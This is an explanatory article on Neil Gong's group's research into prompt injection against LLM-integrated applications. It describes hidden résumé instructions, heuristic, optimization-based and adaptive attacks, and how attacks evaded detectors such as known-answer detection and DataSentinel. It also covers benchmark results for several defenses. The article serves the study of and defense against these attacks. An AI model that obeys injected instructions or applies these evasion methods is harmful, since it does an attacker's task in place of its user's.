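# Neil Zhenqiang Gong on how far defenses protect LLM-integrated applications

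## What a prompt injection attack is, and why applications are open to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Such software, called an LLM-integrated application, answers a user by sending the model an instruction and some data, such as a request for a summary along with a web page, or a question about a job applicant along with the applicant's résumé. The data often comes from someone the user has never met. If that person plants the right text in it, the model does that person's task instead of the user's. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first in its 2023 list for LLM applications. *SoK* (2026), a study of the range of possible injection attacks, cites the 2026 edition, where prompt injection is still numbered LLM01.

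Neil Zhenqiang Gong is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke University. His university page, *Neil Gong*, lists his interests as cybersecurity and trustworthy AI. His main coauthors on prompt injection are Yupei Liu and Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University, Yuqi Jia of Duke, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, where Gong earned his doctorate in 2015.

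The group's standing example is automated résumé screening. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) imagine a hiring manager whose application asks the model whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and tells it to answer yes or no. The data is the text extracted from the applicant's PDF. An applicant without the experience should get a "no", but this applicant adds a line telling the model to print "yes", perhaps in white letters on the white page so that the manager will not see it but the extraction software will still pick it up. The model prints "yes", and the manager has no reason to doubt it.

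### The formal definition

Before 2023, research papers and blog posts mostly described injection through case studies of this kind. Liu and colleagues, with Gong as senior author, objected that case studies provided no common way to design attacks, compare them or measure a defense. In a 2024 talk, Gong said a formal model provides a basis for studying attacks and defenses scientifically.

Their definition uses two tasks, each with an instruction and data. The target task, which the user wants done, has instruction sₜ and data xₜ. The injected task, which the attacker wants done in its place, has instruction sₑ and data xₑ. Write f for the model and ⊕ for the joining of two strings. With no attack, the application returns

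f(sₜ ⊕ xₜ).

An attack is a procedure A that builds contaminated data x̃ from three ingredients:

x̃ = A(xₜ, sₑ, xₑ).

The application does not detect the change and returns f(sₜ ⊕ x̃). The attack succeeds if the model accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

In the hiring example, sₜ is the question about PyTorch and xₜ is the text of the résumé. The injected instruction sₑ is the order to print, and the injected data xₑ is the word "yes". The simplest choice of A appends the injected instruction and data to the résumé, so that x̃ = xₜ ⊕ sₑ ⊕ xₑ, and the model receives the question, the résumé, the order and the word as a single string. The more elaborate hand-written attacks in the paper differ from this one only in the text they put between the résumé and the order. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) call that text the separator in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against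 Prompt Injection Attacks*. They also define success more precisely. Each task has a correct response, and the attack succeeds when the model's reply means the same as the correct response to the injected task.

With success defined this way, a researcher can pair any target task with any injected task whose answer is known, run an attack, and count how often it succeeds. Liu and colleagues define a "prompt" as an instruction, or an instruction with data, but never data alone. An applicant who falsely claims ten years of PyTorch experience therefore hasn't injected a prompt, because the claim is only data.

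### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security researchers use a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, to judge a defense. Gong's course slides, *Prompt Injection Attacks*, start from those three headings, and the 2023 paper gives the details of each.

The attacker wants the application to give a reply of the attacker's choosing. That reply may differ only slightly from the correct one ("non-spam" for "spam"), or it may have nothing to do with the user's request. The attacker knows that the application uses an LLM. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the instruction nor which model the application uses, which fits the case of a job applicant who cannot test an attack on the employer's system beforehand. The attacker can put any text into the data but cannot alter the instruction or tamper with the model.

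Gong's slides also include a case that Liu and colleagues leave out, in which the user attacks the application. The user tries to extract the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, which many developers keep secret.

How impressive a result is depends on the threat model. An attack is more impressive the less knowledge and capability it needs, and a defense is more impressive the more of both it can withstand. A defense should also hold even against an attacker with a weaker goal. Stopping an attacker who has never heard of the defense is therefore an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that the defense would stop an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

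### Two root causes, and whether they are permanent

Jia and colleagues, again with Gong as senior author, call LLMs "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection for two reasons. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and a prompt holds its instruction and its data in one string, with nothing that reliably separates them. Either property alone would do little harm, because a model that didn't follow instructions wouldn't follow an injected one, and a model that could tell the manager's question from the applicant's text could answer the question without following instructions in the text.

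Some evidence supports the first cause. Among the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023, larger ones tended to be easier to attack (a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success), and the researchers suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better. The result is inconclusive, because there were only ten models and they differed in much besides size. Jatmo, a defense by Piet and colleagues that the 2023 paper describes, provides more direct evidence. Its designers take a model that was never trained to follow instructions and fine-tune it for one task, so it does not follow the applicant's instructions. But the resulting model can do only that task, so it lacks the versatility that makes LLMs appealing.

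The second cause is harder to remove. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never become a command. An LLM has no such division between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

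*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further. A transformer, the design behind current LLMs, turns instructions and data into vectors in the same space, and the paper proves that perfect prevention is impossible for such a design if it lacks enforced separation between control and data. The paper compares this with the ordinary computer, which keeps code and data in one memory and has therefore been open to attacks that pass data off as code. Computers kept the shared memory but added safeguards. The NCSC cites ARM processors, which tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags. The proof therefore also indicates that a better model would need enforced separation.

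Nobody has yet shown how to build a model that separates instructions from data and remains as useful as present LLMs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate designs, including blocks of data that the model cannot execute and attention mechanisms that track where each piece of text came from. It warns that labels on text may have no real effect. A paper on "role confusion", quoted at length in Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), supports that concern. It reports that the tags marking who is speaking in a prompt do not survive into the model's internal representations, and it predicts that defense will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models come to perceive roles.

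Both causes lie in how developers now build and train models, and they will last as long as those methods do. Jia and colleagues use no stronger word than "inherently", and they do not say that the weakness is permanent. In another set of course slides, *Defenses against Prompt Injection*, Gong defines prevention as redesigning LLM systems "to ensure correctness under attacks", which suggests that he does not think redesign is hopeless.

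### Jailbreaking and adversarial examples

Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection. In jailbreaking, the model refuses a request because it is unsafe, and the attacker rewords the request until the model complies. The task stays the same. In prompt injection, the attacker replaces the task with a different one, and both tasks may be harmless, as printing "yes" is. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to protect the hiring manager.

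An adversarial example is an input with small, carefully chosen changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Gong's lecture uses the classic example of a panda picture with added noise, which an image classifier mistakes for a monkey. Here too, the attack changes only the data, and the model's task is still to classify images. Gong associates adversarial examples with specialized models and prompt injection with general-purpose ones, where the attacker may inject an instruction to change the task.

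A prompt injection attack is harder to distinguish from an ordinary error when the attacker's task is of the same type as the user's. If a spammer gets a spam filter to print "non-spam", for example, the result looks like an ordinary misclassification. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues therefore had to choose target and injected examples with different correct answers, because otherwise they could not have told a successful attack from a correct reply.

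### Kinds of attack, kinds of defense, and how to measure them

A heuristic attack uses hand-written text to divert the model, for instance by suggesting that the user's task is already complete. All the attacks in the 2023 benchmark are of this type, and the strongest, Combined Attack, uses several of these tricks together. In an optimization-based attack, the attacker defines a score for how close the model's reply comes to the desired one, and a program changes the text token by token to improve the score. The resulting text is often gibberish to a human reader. Some of these searches need full access to the model's internals, some need only its replies, and some need neither. An adaptive attack, which can be of either type, targets a particular defense using knowledge of how it works.

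A prevention-based defense changes the prompt, the model or the way the model runs, so that the application still does the target task when the data is contaminated. A detection-based defense labels data at run time as contaminated or clean. Localization then finds the injected prompt within contaminated data, and recovery restores the clean data so that the application can finish its job. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the literature had no methods for recovery, and that detection without it ends in denial of service, because blocking the attacker's "yes" still leaves the manager without an answer.

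Four measures recur in the group's work.

| Measure | What it records | What a defender wants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success value (ASV) | How well the model performs the injected task under attack, from 0 to 1 | Near 0 |
| Utility | How well the application does its proper task when there is no attack | No loss |
| False positive rate | The share of clean data that a detector wrongly flags | Near 0 |
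| False negative rate | The share of contaminated data that a detector misses | Near 0 |

To compute the ASV, the researchers pair target examples with injected examples, attack each pair, and score the reply against the correct answer yₑ to the injected task:

ASV = average of Mₑ[ f(sₜ ⊕ A(xₜ, sₑ, xₑ)), yₑ ].

The scoring rule Mₑ depends on the task. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a summary, it measures word overlap with a reference summary. Jia and colleagues use the term success "value" because overlap is not a rate.

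This makes a moderate ASV easy to misread. GPT-4 scored only 0.41 on the summarization task when the researchers gave it that task directly, so an ASV of 0.41 there means the attack worked about as well as it could. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a matching rate, which compares the model's reply under attack with its reply to the injected prompt alone.

A detector's false positive rate also measures its utility, because every false alarm holds up a legitimate task. The acceptable rate depends on how rare attacks are, and until recently there was hardly any data on that.

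### Hidden text in 200,000 real résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the recurring example of résumé screening using real résumés in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. The team, which includes Gong, Yuqi Jia and Song, worked with the recruiting company hireEZ on 196,682 résumés stripped of personal details. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs, between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and date back to July 2019.

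The researchers built two detectors that look for text a machine can extract but a person cannot see. The first applies rules about font size, color and visible ink, then uses an LLM to judge whether the suspicious passages are attempts at manipulation or accidents of formatting. The second uses a vision model to find differences between the page image and the extracted text. The first was much cheaper, at about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and the team ran it on both collections. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the first collection and 0.91% of the second.

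Zhang and colleagues call the figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss cases, but it also raises false alarms. From a manual check, they estimate that 86% of its flags are correct, which would lower the rate to about 0.9% if that holds across both collections. They found no missed cases in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample of that size would contain none more than a third of the time even if 1% of those résumés were missed cases. The evidence therefore supports "roughly 1%" but not quite "at least 1%".

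In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text gives no instructions and consists only of keywords (lists of skills, invented experience, requirements copied from the job advertisement). Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection. It would not qualify under the 2023 definition, which does not treat bare data as a prompt. It is closer to the adversarial examples in Gong's lecture, because the screening task stays the same. The practice also predates LLM screening, since applicants were already hiding keywords from human readers in 2019 to fool ordinary keyword search. By the paper's percentages, about 140 résumés, or roughly 7 in 10,000, contain hidden instructions. All of these were heuristic attacks, and the team found no optimization-based ones.

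Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke's news story on the study, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. It quotes Gong as surprised by "how quickly the tactic is spreading". But the paper shows that the share of such résumés in the job-matching collection fell over the same months, from around 1.5% to around 1.0%, so most of the increase must come from a much larger flow of résumés. In the longer record from the tracking systems, the share rose from between 0.6% and 0.8% in earlier years to about 1.2% in 2024, but was back at 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Gong's remark therefore fits 2024 better than the period that followed.

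Contamination this rare makes reliable detection difficult. If 1% of résumés are contaminated, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will raise about as many false alarms as correct ones. On a test set with that proportion, DataSentinel, a general-purpose detector from Gong's own group, caught 87% of the contaminated résumés, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. Two other general-purpose detectors, PromptGuard and PromptArmor, caught 7% or less. All three examine only the text, so they have difficulty distinguishing a hidden list of skills from an ordinary one.

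The study does not show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. The résumés carried no record of hiring decisions, and the team chose not to test the injections on live screening systems, to avoid harming applicants. Gong told Kingery that a few years ago such attacks "would have been completely effective", but this is his judgment, not a finding of the study. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined injected prompts on real web pages and found that models complied in at most 8% of cases, with smaller models reading plain text complying most often. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 37 real-world applications were more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually test. The researchers wrote those attacks themselves, and professionals presumably write better ones than most website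 owners or job applicants do.

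## What counts as a working defense, and how existing ones scored

In their 2025 critical evaluation, Jia and colleagues argue that many of the successes researchers report for their own prompt injection defenses come from tests that were too easy. The paper is the fullest statement of the standard that Gong and his coauthors apply.

### The standard

Jia and colleagues argue that a defense has to withstand every attack, because an attacker can try any of them and needs only one that works. They conclude that a fair test includes heuristic, optimization-based and adaptive attacks, and that a defense's designers should make a "best-effort attempt" at the adaptive ones. They point to the history of adversarial examples, where attacks designed against a particular defense often broke it soon after publication. In one paper they cite, from 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten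 detection methods.

The attacker can also choose the injected task, but several defense papers measured success mainly with one injected prompt, which tells the model to print a fixed phrase. A model that ignores this instruction may still follow a different one, so Jia and colleagues want defenses tested on many pairings of target and injected tasks.

A working defense must also preserve the model's utility, meaning its ability to do many things, because that ability is why developers pay for large language models. Some defense papers measure the loss of utility by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers the defended model's answer to that of a reference model. If the defended and undefended versions win about equally often, the designers conclude that the defense does not reduce utility. Jia and colleagues object that both versions may be equally poor, and that a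 weak reference model makes both look good. They ask for scores against known correct answers.

A common measure for detectors is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen contaminated sample a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means a perfect ranking. But a detector in use also needs a threshold above which it raises the alarm, and a badly placed threshold can cause many false alarms or missed attacks even when the ranking is perfect. Jia and colleagues therefore ask for false positive and false negative rates.

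Every defense they tested fails this standard on effectiveness, utility or both. The standard is right for judging a claim that a defense has solved the problem, but it is stricter than some users need today. All the hidden instructions that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés were heuristic attacks, so a defense that stopped only those would still have been useful to the employers. However, applicants copy whatever works, and once a defense is widely used, someone has a reason to look for a way around it.

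### The 2023 benchmark

Liu and colleagues made the first large comparison, which covered five attacks, ten defenses, ten models and seven tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarization. Each task served as both target and injected task, giving 49 combinations. The results are now dated, since GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study and all five attacks were heuristic. With no defense, Combined Attack had an average ASV of 0.75 on GPT-4. Even the simplest attack, which only appends the injected task to the data, reached 0.62.

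Five of the defenses were prevention methods that need no retraining. The figures below are averages of the paper's GPT-4 results over the seven target tasks.

| Prevention method | What it does | ASV of Combined Attack | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | | 0.75 | |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the data first | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Instructional prevention | Warns the model to keep to its instruction | 0.38 | −0.02 |
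| Retokenization | Splits words into smaller tokens | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Sandwich prevention | Repeats the instruction after the data | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Delimiters | Puts the data between quotation marks | 0.48 | −0.08 |

Paraphrasing gave the most protection but also reduced task performance the most, though the loss varied greatly by task. Nearly half of it came from grammar correction, where the score fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because a reworded sentence is no longer the one the user wanted corrected. Spam detection lost only 0.02, but the attack's ASV on that task was still 0.25. Instructional prevention reduced performance the least, but it did almost nothing to protect summarization, where the ASV stayed at 0.73.

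The detectors had different weaknesses. Two measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. Injected prompts in ordinary English are not improbable, and these detectors missed 94% and 80% of the contaminated data on average. Another method asks the model itself whether the data is safe to process. It caught every attack but also flagged about 41% of the clean data, including 93% of the samples in hate-speech detection. A fourth checks whether the reply is a valid answer to the user's question. This works when the only valid answers are "spam" and "non-spam", but it missed every attack on summarization and grammar correction, where almost any text could be a valid answer.

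The best detector was known-answer detection, an idea that Yohei Nakajima posted on Twitter in 2022. Before the application uses the data, it sends the data to a model with an instruction to repeat a secret key, such as seven random characters, and ignore the text that follows. The detector labels the data clean if the model repeats the key. Otherwise, something in the data has probably diverted the model from its instruction, and the detector flags the data as contaminated. Against Combined Attack, it missed about 4% of contaminated data on average and raised false alarms on one of the seven tasks.

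The detector did much worse against some of the weaker attacks. Liu and colleagues tried the other four attacks with sentiment analysis as the injected task. When the target task was grammar correction, the detector missed 53% of the plainest attacks, 76% of those that tell the model to ignore its instructions and 86% of those that falsely present the user's task as finished. In most of the missed cases, the model did the injected task. The detector catches an attack only if the attack overrides the detector's own instruction, but an attack can fail to do that and still override the user's. An attacker facing this detector would therefore do better with a weaker attack than with the strongest one in the benchmark, so a defense needs testing against more than one attack.

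Liu and colleagues left adaptive attacks on known-answer detection to future work. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested one in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025). It cut the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, and the injected task succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attack needed neither the model's weights nor an optimization procedure. They argue that the design is at fault because the detector's instruction and the suspect data are in the same prompt, so the secret key is not really hidden from an attacker who expects it. The attack worked especially well on detectors trained to be more easily diverted, including DataSentinel, from Gong's own group.

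The 2023 paper concluded that "no existing defenses are sufficient". It repeats this separately for prevention and for detection, so the conclusion includes known-answer detection, even though that method did well on average.

### The 2025 tests

Newer defenses, available by 2025, change the model itself. StruQ trains a model to take instructions only from a marked part of the prompt. SecAlign shows the model good and bad replies to contaminated data and trains it to prefer the good ones. Their designers had reported ASVs close to 0 for heuristic attacks. For optimization-based attacks, they had reported 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign.

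Jia and colleagues downloaded the released models, which build on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on two benchmarks. One uses the seven tasks from 2023, and the other, MMLU-PI, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The table lists the seven-task figure first and the MMLU-PI figure second.

| Model | Utility | ASV, heuristic attack | ASV, optimization-based attack | ASV, adaptive optimization-based attack |
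|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defenses did well against the heuristic attack, leaving ASVs of 0.03 to 0.14. Jia and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the attack still works to some degree, but ordinary mistakes may account for much of them. When both tasks are multiple-choice questions, a model that ignores the injection and gets its own question wrong can give the attacker's answer by accident.

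They can't account for the optimization-based results. StruQ failed almost completely, and an adaptive attack tailored to how both defenses separate instructions from data raised its ASV to 1.00. SecAlign did better on the seven tasks, where even the adaptive attack reached only 0.46, but on the exam questions it was nearly as vulnerable as StruQ.

The defenses also reduced utility considerably. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 0.25, so a fall from 0.45 to about 0.35 removes roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The size of the loss depends on the starting model, though. The paper's appendix reports results for another set of StruQ and SecAlign models, which their designers had trained from the base version of Llama-3-8B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions. In these models, the defenses lowered utility by only 0.03 to 0.05, and the win rates against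 an undefended counterpart were close to 50%, as the designers had reported. But all of these models, including the undefended one, scored below Meta's own instruction-following model, which makes the win rates misleading. The security results in the appendix were no better, with ASVs from 0.64 to 0.96 for the optimization-based attack before any adaptation.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with Instruction Hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The model kept good utility (0.71 and 0.73), but the heuristic Combined Attack alone reached ASVs of 0.68 and 0.75. A widely used product with this defense was therefore still easy to attack with hand-written text from 2023. The test did not include a version of GPT-4o mini without this training, so it cannot show how much the method helped.

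AUC does not measure how well a detector's threshold is set, and both detectors in the study made many errors despite high AUCs. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven tasks but a false positive rate of 0.89, so it would have stopped nearly all legitimate work. In the résumé study, it instead missed nearly all of the contaminated résumés. Attention Tracker looks for signs that the model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to something in the data. It had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both benchmarks, but it missed 69% of the attacks on the exam questions because its threshold was badly set.

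Jia and colleagues then optimized attacks to evade Attention Tracker and make the model do the injected task. When the search could change only the separator, the detector's false negative rate was 0.66 on the seven tasks and 1.00 on the exam questions. When it could also change the injected instruction, the rate on the seven tasks rose to 0.96. In the separator-only test, every attack that got past the detector also succeeded against the model.

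### Objections to the tests

The optimization-based attacks in these tests are slow to compute, so Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 cases from the seven tasks and 25 from the exam questions. This makes the smaller differences unreliable. SecAlign's rise from 0.72 to 0.88 on the exam questions, for example, comes from four cases. The main finding still holds, because an observed 0.80 in 50 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.89, all far above the 0.04 that StruQ's designers had reported.

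A more serious objection is that the attacks need the model's weights. Sizhe Chen, the first author of both StruQ and SecAlign, makes this point with another team in a later paper, *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), though not as a reply to Jia and colleagues. Chen's team writes that optimization-based attacks are much stronger but generally require the weights, the prompt template and details of the defense. A job applicant has none of these. But anyone can download the weights of the models in the 2025 tests.

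The new defense in that paper puts five specially trained tokens in front of the prompt, and a developer can leave them out when security matters less. On the largest benchmark, with over 31,000 samples, it cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to 0.24%, averaged over four models of seven or eight billion parameters. The success rate of optimization-based attacks fell only from 95.2% to 48.8%, even though the injected task in that test was still to print one fixed phrase. The designers' own figures therefore show the same gap between the two kinds of attack. Carlini and Wagner, who broke the ten detectors in 2017, are coauthors of the paper. Chen and colleagues train on replies that the undefended model wrote itself and call this crucial for preserving utility, which suggests that some of the utility loss in the 2025 tests came from the choice of training examples and is avoidable.

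Strong automated attacks do not always need the model's weights, either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, ETH Zurich, 2026) compared a search that uses the weights with one in which another language model rewrites the injected prompt after seeing how the target responds. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the rewriting method succeeded 45.2% of the time and the weight-based one 24.1%. The tested models had no added defense, so the result does not carry over directly to StruQ or SecAlign. The attacker also needs to query the target many times, and attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Lack of access is therefore still a real obstacle, and the objection is strongest for an employer's private screening system and weakest for a public chatbot.

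The defended models were also small, with eight billion parameters. A larger successor, Meta-SecAlign-70B, has 70 billion. Yuyang Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it and six other models in *On Task, Off Track*. (Yuyang Gong, of Nanyang Technological University, is not Neil Gong.) They compared the usual injected tasks, which are unrelated to the user's request, with tasks that stay close to it. If the user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., the injected prompt asks for the same announcement with the time changed to 11. Each attack had three attempts, and the researchers excluded errors that the model also made without an injection.

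On unrelated tasks, at least one attempt succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B in 3.2% of cases. On the closely related tasks, this rose to 36.7% when the attack aimed for an incorrect answer and 18.4% when it aimed for a harmful one. None of these attacks used the model's weights, an optimized separator or any knowledge of the defense. The result supports Jia and colleagues' demand for varied injected tasks, and it shows that even their own benchmarks, which pair tasks at random, may miss an easy attack.

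### Are more powerful models more vulnerable?

One of Gong's lecture slides reads, "More powerful LLMs are more vulnerable," and shows the 2023 results that gave a correlation of 0.63 between model size and attack success. The slides cite papers from 2025 and 2026, so he was still teaching this well after the benchmark appeared.

The correlation could also arise because more capable models do the injected task better once diverted, which raises their ASV even if they are no easier to divert. The matching rate largely removes this effect by comparing the response under attack with the model's own reply to the injected task, and its correlation with size was almost the same, at 0.64. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.9. The result also depends heavily on GPT-4, which the paper lists at 1.5 trillion parameters, more than four times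 the next largest model. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count.

In July 2026, Gong told Kingery that résumé attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years earlier. He added that AI screeners then "wouldn't have questioned it", which implies that today's screeners, which run on more powerful models, sometimes do. The remark is hard to reconcile with the slide as a general law, but the two are consistent if the slide describes models as they were in 2023, when developers had trained them to follow instructions but had done little to teach them which instructions to ignore.

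It is also hard to reconcile with newer measurements. The query-only search succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, a far more powerful model. This doesn't prove that more powerful models are safer, since the two models differ in training as well as in size, and the success rate against GPT-5 rose to about 30% over four attempts.

Yuyang Gong and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All seven were more vulnerable to the closely related tasks than to the unrelated ones. But their order of vulnerability changed depending on whether the attacker wanted an incorrect answer or a harmful one, so how powerful the models are cannot predict their order for both aims.

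## The defenses that Gong's group proposes

Gong's group has also built defenses of its own, which can be judged by the standard it set for others.

### From detection to recovery

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) concede in *DataSentinel*, the paper on their detector, that nobody would need a detector if the application's model were perfectly robust. But they argue that more than a decade of research on adversarial examples has shown how hard such robustness is to achieve, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve it without giving up the model's general usefulness. A detector also leaves the application unchanged. It doesn't reduce utility unless it raises false alarms, and an outside company can supply it.

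But a detector can only stop a task. As Liu and colleagues noted in 2023, this leaves the user's task undone, which is a denial of service. An employer can ask an applicant for another résumé, but when a shop summarizes product reviews, one hostile reviewer could block the whole summary by posting a review that the detector flags. To finish the task, the application has to find the injected prompt, remove it and process the rest.

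### DataSentinel

DataSentinel, which the group presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, uses the same rule as known-answer detection. It counts the data x as contaminated if the secret key k is missing from the reply g(d ⊕ x), where g is the detector model and d is its instruction.

Liu and colleagues train the detector model, g, in a new way: they make it *more* vulnerable to injection than an ordinary model. This would be dangerous in the application itself, but it helps in a detector, because a model that follows any stray instruction will fail to repeat the key whenever the data contains such an instruction.

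The training simulates a game. The attacker searches for contaminated data x̃ that makes the detector repeat the key and also makes the application's model f give yₑ, the correct response to the injected task. The defender then adjusts g so that it no longer repeats the key on that data but still repeats it on clean data. Write ℓ(a, b) for a loss that is small when the model's output b is close to the text a. The objective is

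min over g of { average over task pairs of max over x̃ of [ −ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ x̃)) − α·ℓ(yₑ, f(sₜ ⊕ x̃)) ] + β · average over clean data of ℓ(k, g(d ⊕ xₜ)) }.

The expression in square brackets is the attacker's score, which is high when both of the attacker's aims succeed. The defender tries to minimize the highest score the attacker can reach. The last term penalizes false alarms, and the weights α and β, both set to 1, control the balance.

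An exact solution was infeasible, so the researchers approximated one. They let the simulated attacker change only the separator, and they alternated ten steps of token search with 500 steps of training for three rounds. They trained on 500 news texts with an instruction to summarize them. The whole process took about three hours on one graphics card, or $0.90 at rental prices.

The team tested DataSentinel with Mistral-7B as the detector and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the application's model. They ran nine published attacks, three of them optimization-based, on the seven tasks from the 2023 benchmark, producing 35,700 contaminated samples. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of contaminated samples in any setting and close to none in most. It wrongly flagged one of 700 clean samples. Known-answer detection without the special training wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean samples and missed up to 21%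 of the samples from one optimization-based attack.

The paper also tests DataSentinel against adaptive attacks, as the group's standard requires. In the strongest attack, the attacker can rewrite all of the data and knows everything about the detector except the key. This attack evaded DataSentinel at most 6% of the time on six of the seven target tasks. Training with the simulated attacker made a difference, since the attack succeeded in 16% to 43% of cases on the same six tasks against a version trained without it.

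The attack evaded DataSentinel 87% of the time on the seventh target task, sentiment analysis, which was also the injected task. When both tasks are of the same type, the attacker can use an adversarial example instead of an instruction. A few added words of complaint, for instance, can turn a positive review into a negative one without giving the detector an instruction to react to. The adaptive tests used no other injected task, although Gong's group asks other designers to test many pairings of target and injected tasks.

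Outside tests are less favorable, since the attack by Choudhary and colleagues worked especially well against DataSentinel. Research on defenses in general is also unfavorable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defense achieved success rates above 90% against many published defenses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that text-based defenses give no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks.

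The group built on the detector in *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They still call it state of the art, but add that stronger detectors could replace it in their method.

### What a flag is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 résumés are contaminated, which is close to the rate in real ones, and that a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%. It catches 95 of the 100 contaminated résumés and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. Slightly more than half of the flagged résumés are therefore clean, so an employer who rejected every flagged applicant would turn away more honest people than cheats. An unflagged résumé is almost certainly clean, because only five of the remaining 9,806 are contaminated.

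Catching more attacks would hardly improve this. Even if the detector missed nothing, only 100 of its 199 flags would be correct. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, 95 of roughly 105 flags would be correct. At the original error rates, a flag justifies checking the text again or trying to clean it, but not rejecting it.

DataSentinel raised one false alarm in 700 samples, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, which is not much better than 1%. All 700 samples came from seven standard datasets, and the detector has done far worse on other text. In the study of real résumés, it caught most of the contaminated ones, but so few of its flags were correct that it must have flagged most of the clean ones too, so a flag was almost no evidence of contamination. On Amazon product reviews, Jia and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 60% of the clean reviews in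 one test and 19% in another. Its designers also warn that it may raise false alarms when the data contains legitimate instructions, such as a chatbot user's own directions for handling a text.

### PromptLocate

PromptLocate looks for the injected prompt in data that a detector has flagged. It first splits the text into segments. A language model represents each word as a vector, and PromptLocate starts a new segment wherever the vectors of two neighboring words point in sufficiently different directions. It doesn't split by sentence, which would be simpler, because an attacker can hide a prompt inside a sentence.

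The second step looks for injected instructions. Jia and colleagues retrain DataSentinel on fragments of text as well as whole samples, because the original missed 81% of contaminated segments when given them one at a time. The retrained version still misses 63%, so the method gives it groups of segments instead. A binary search finds the shortest opening stretch of the text that the detector flags. The method marks the last segment of that stretch as contaminated, sets it aside, and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

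In the hiring example, this step should find the order to print but may overlook the word "yes", which is injected data and not an instruction. The third step therefore examines the text after each injected instruction. Let C be the clean text before the instruction, S the suspect segments after it, and R the text that follows them. The score is

log P(R | sₜ ⊕ C) − log P(R | sₜ ⊕ C ⊕ S),

where P is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2 in the experiments, assigns to R. A positive score means that R is less probable when S comes before it, which suggests that S does not belong. The method removes the shortest S that has a positive score and whose removal satisfies the detector. If there is none, it removes the whole stretch up to the next injected instruction or the end of the text.

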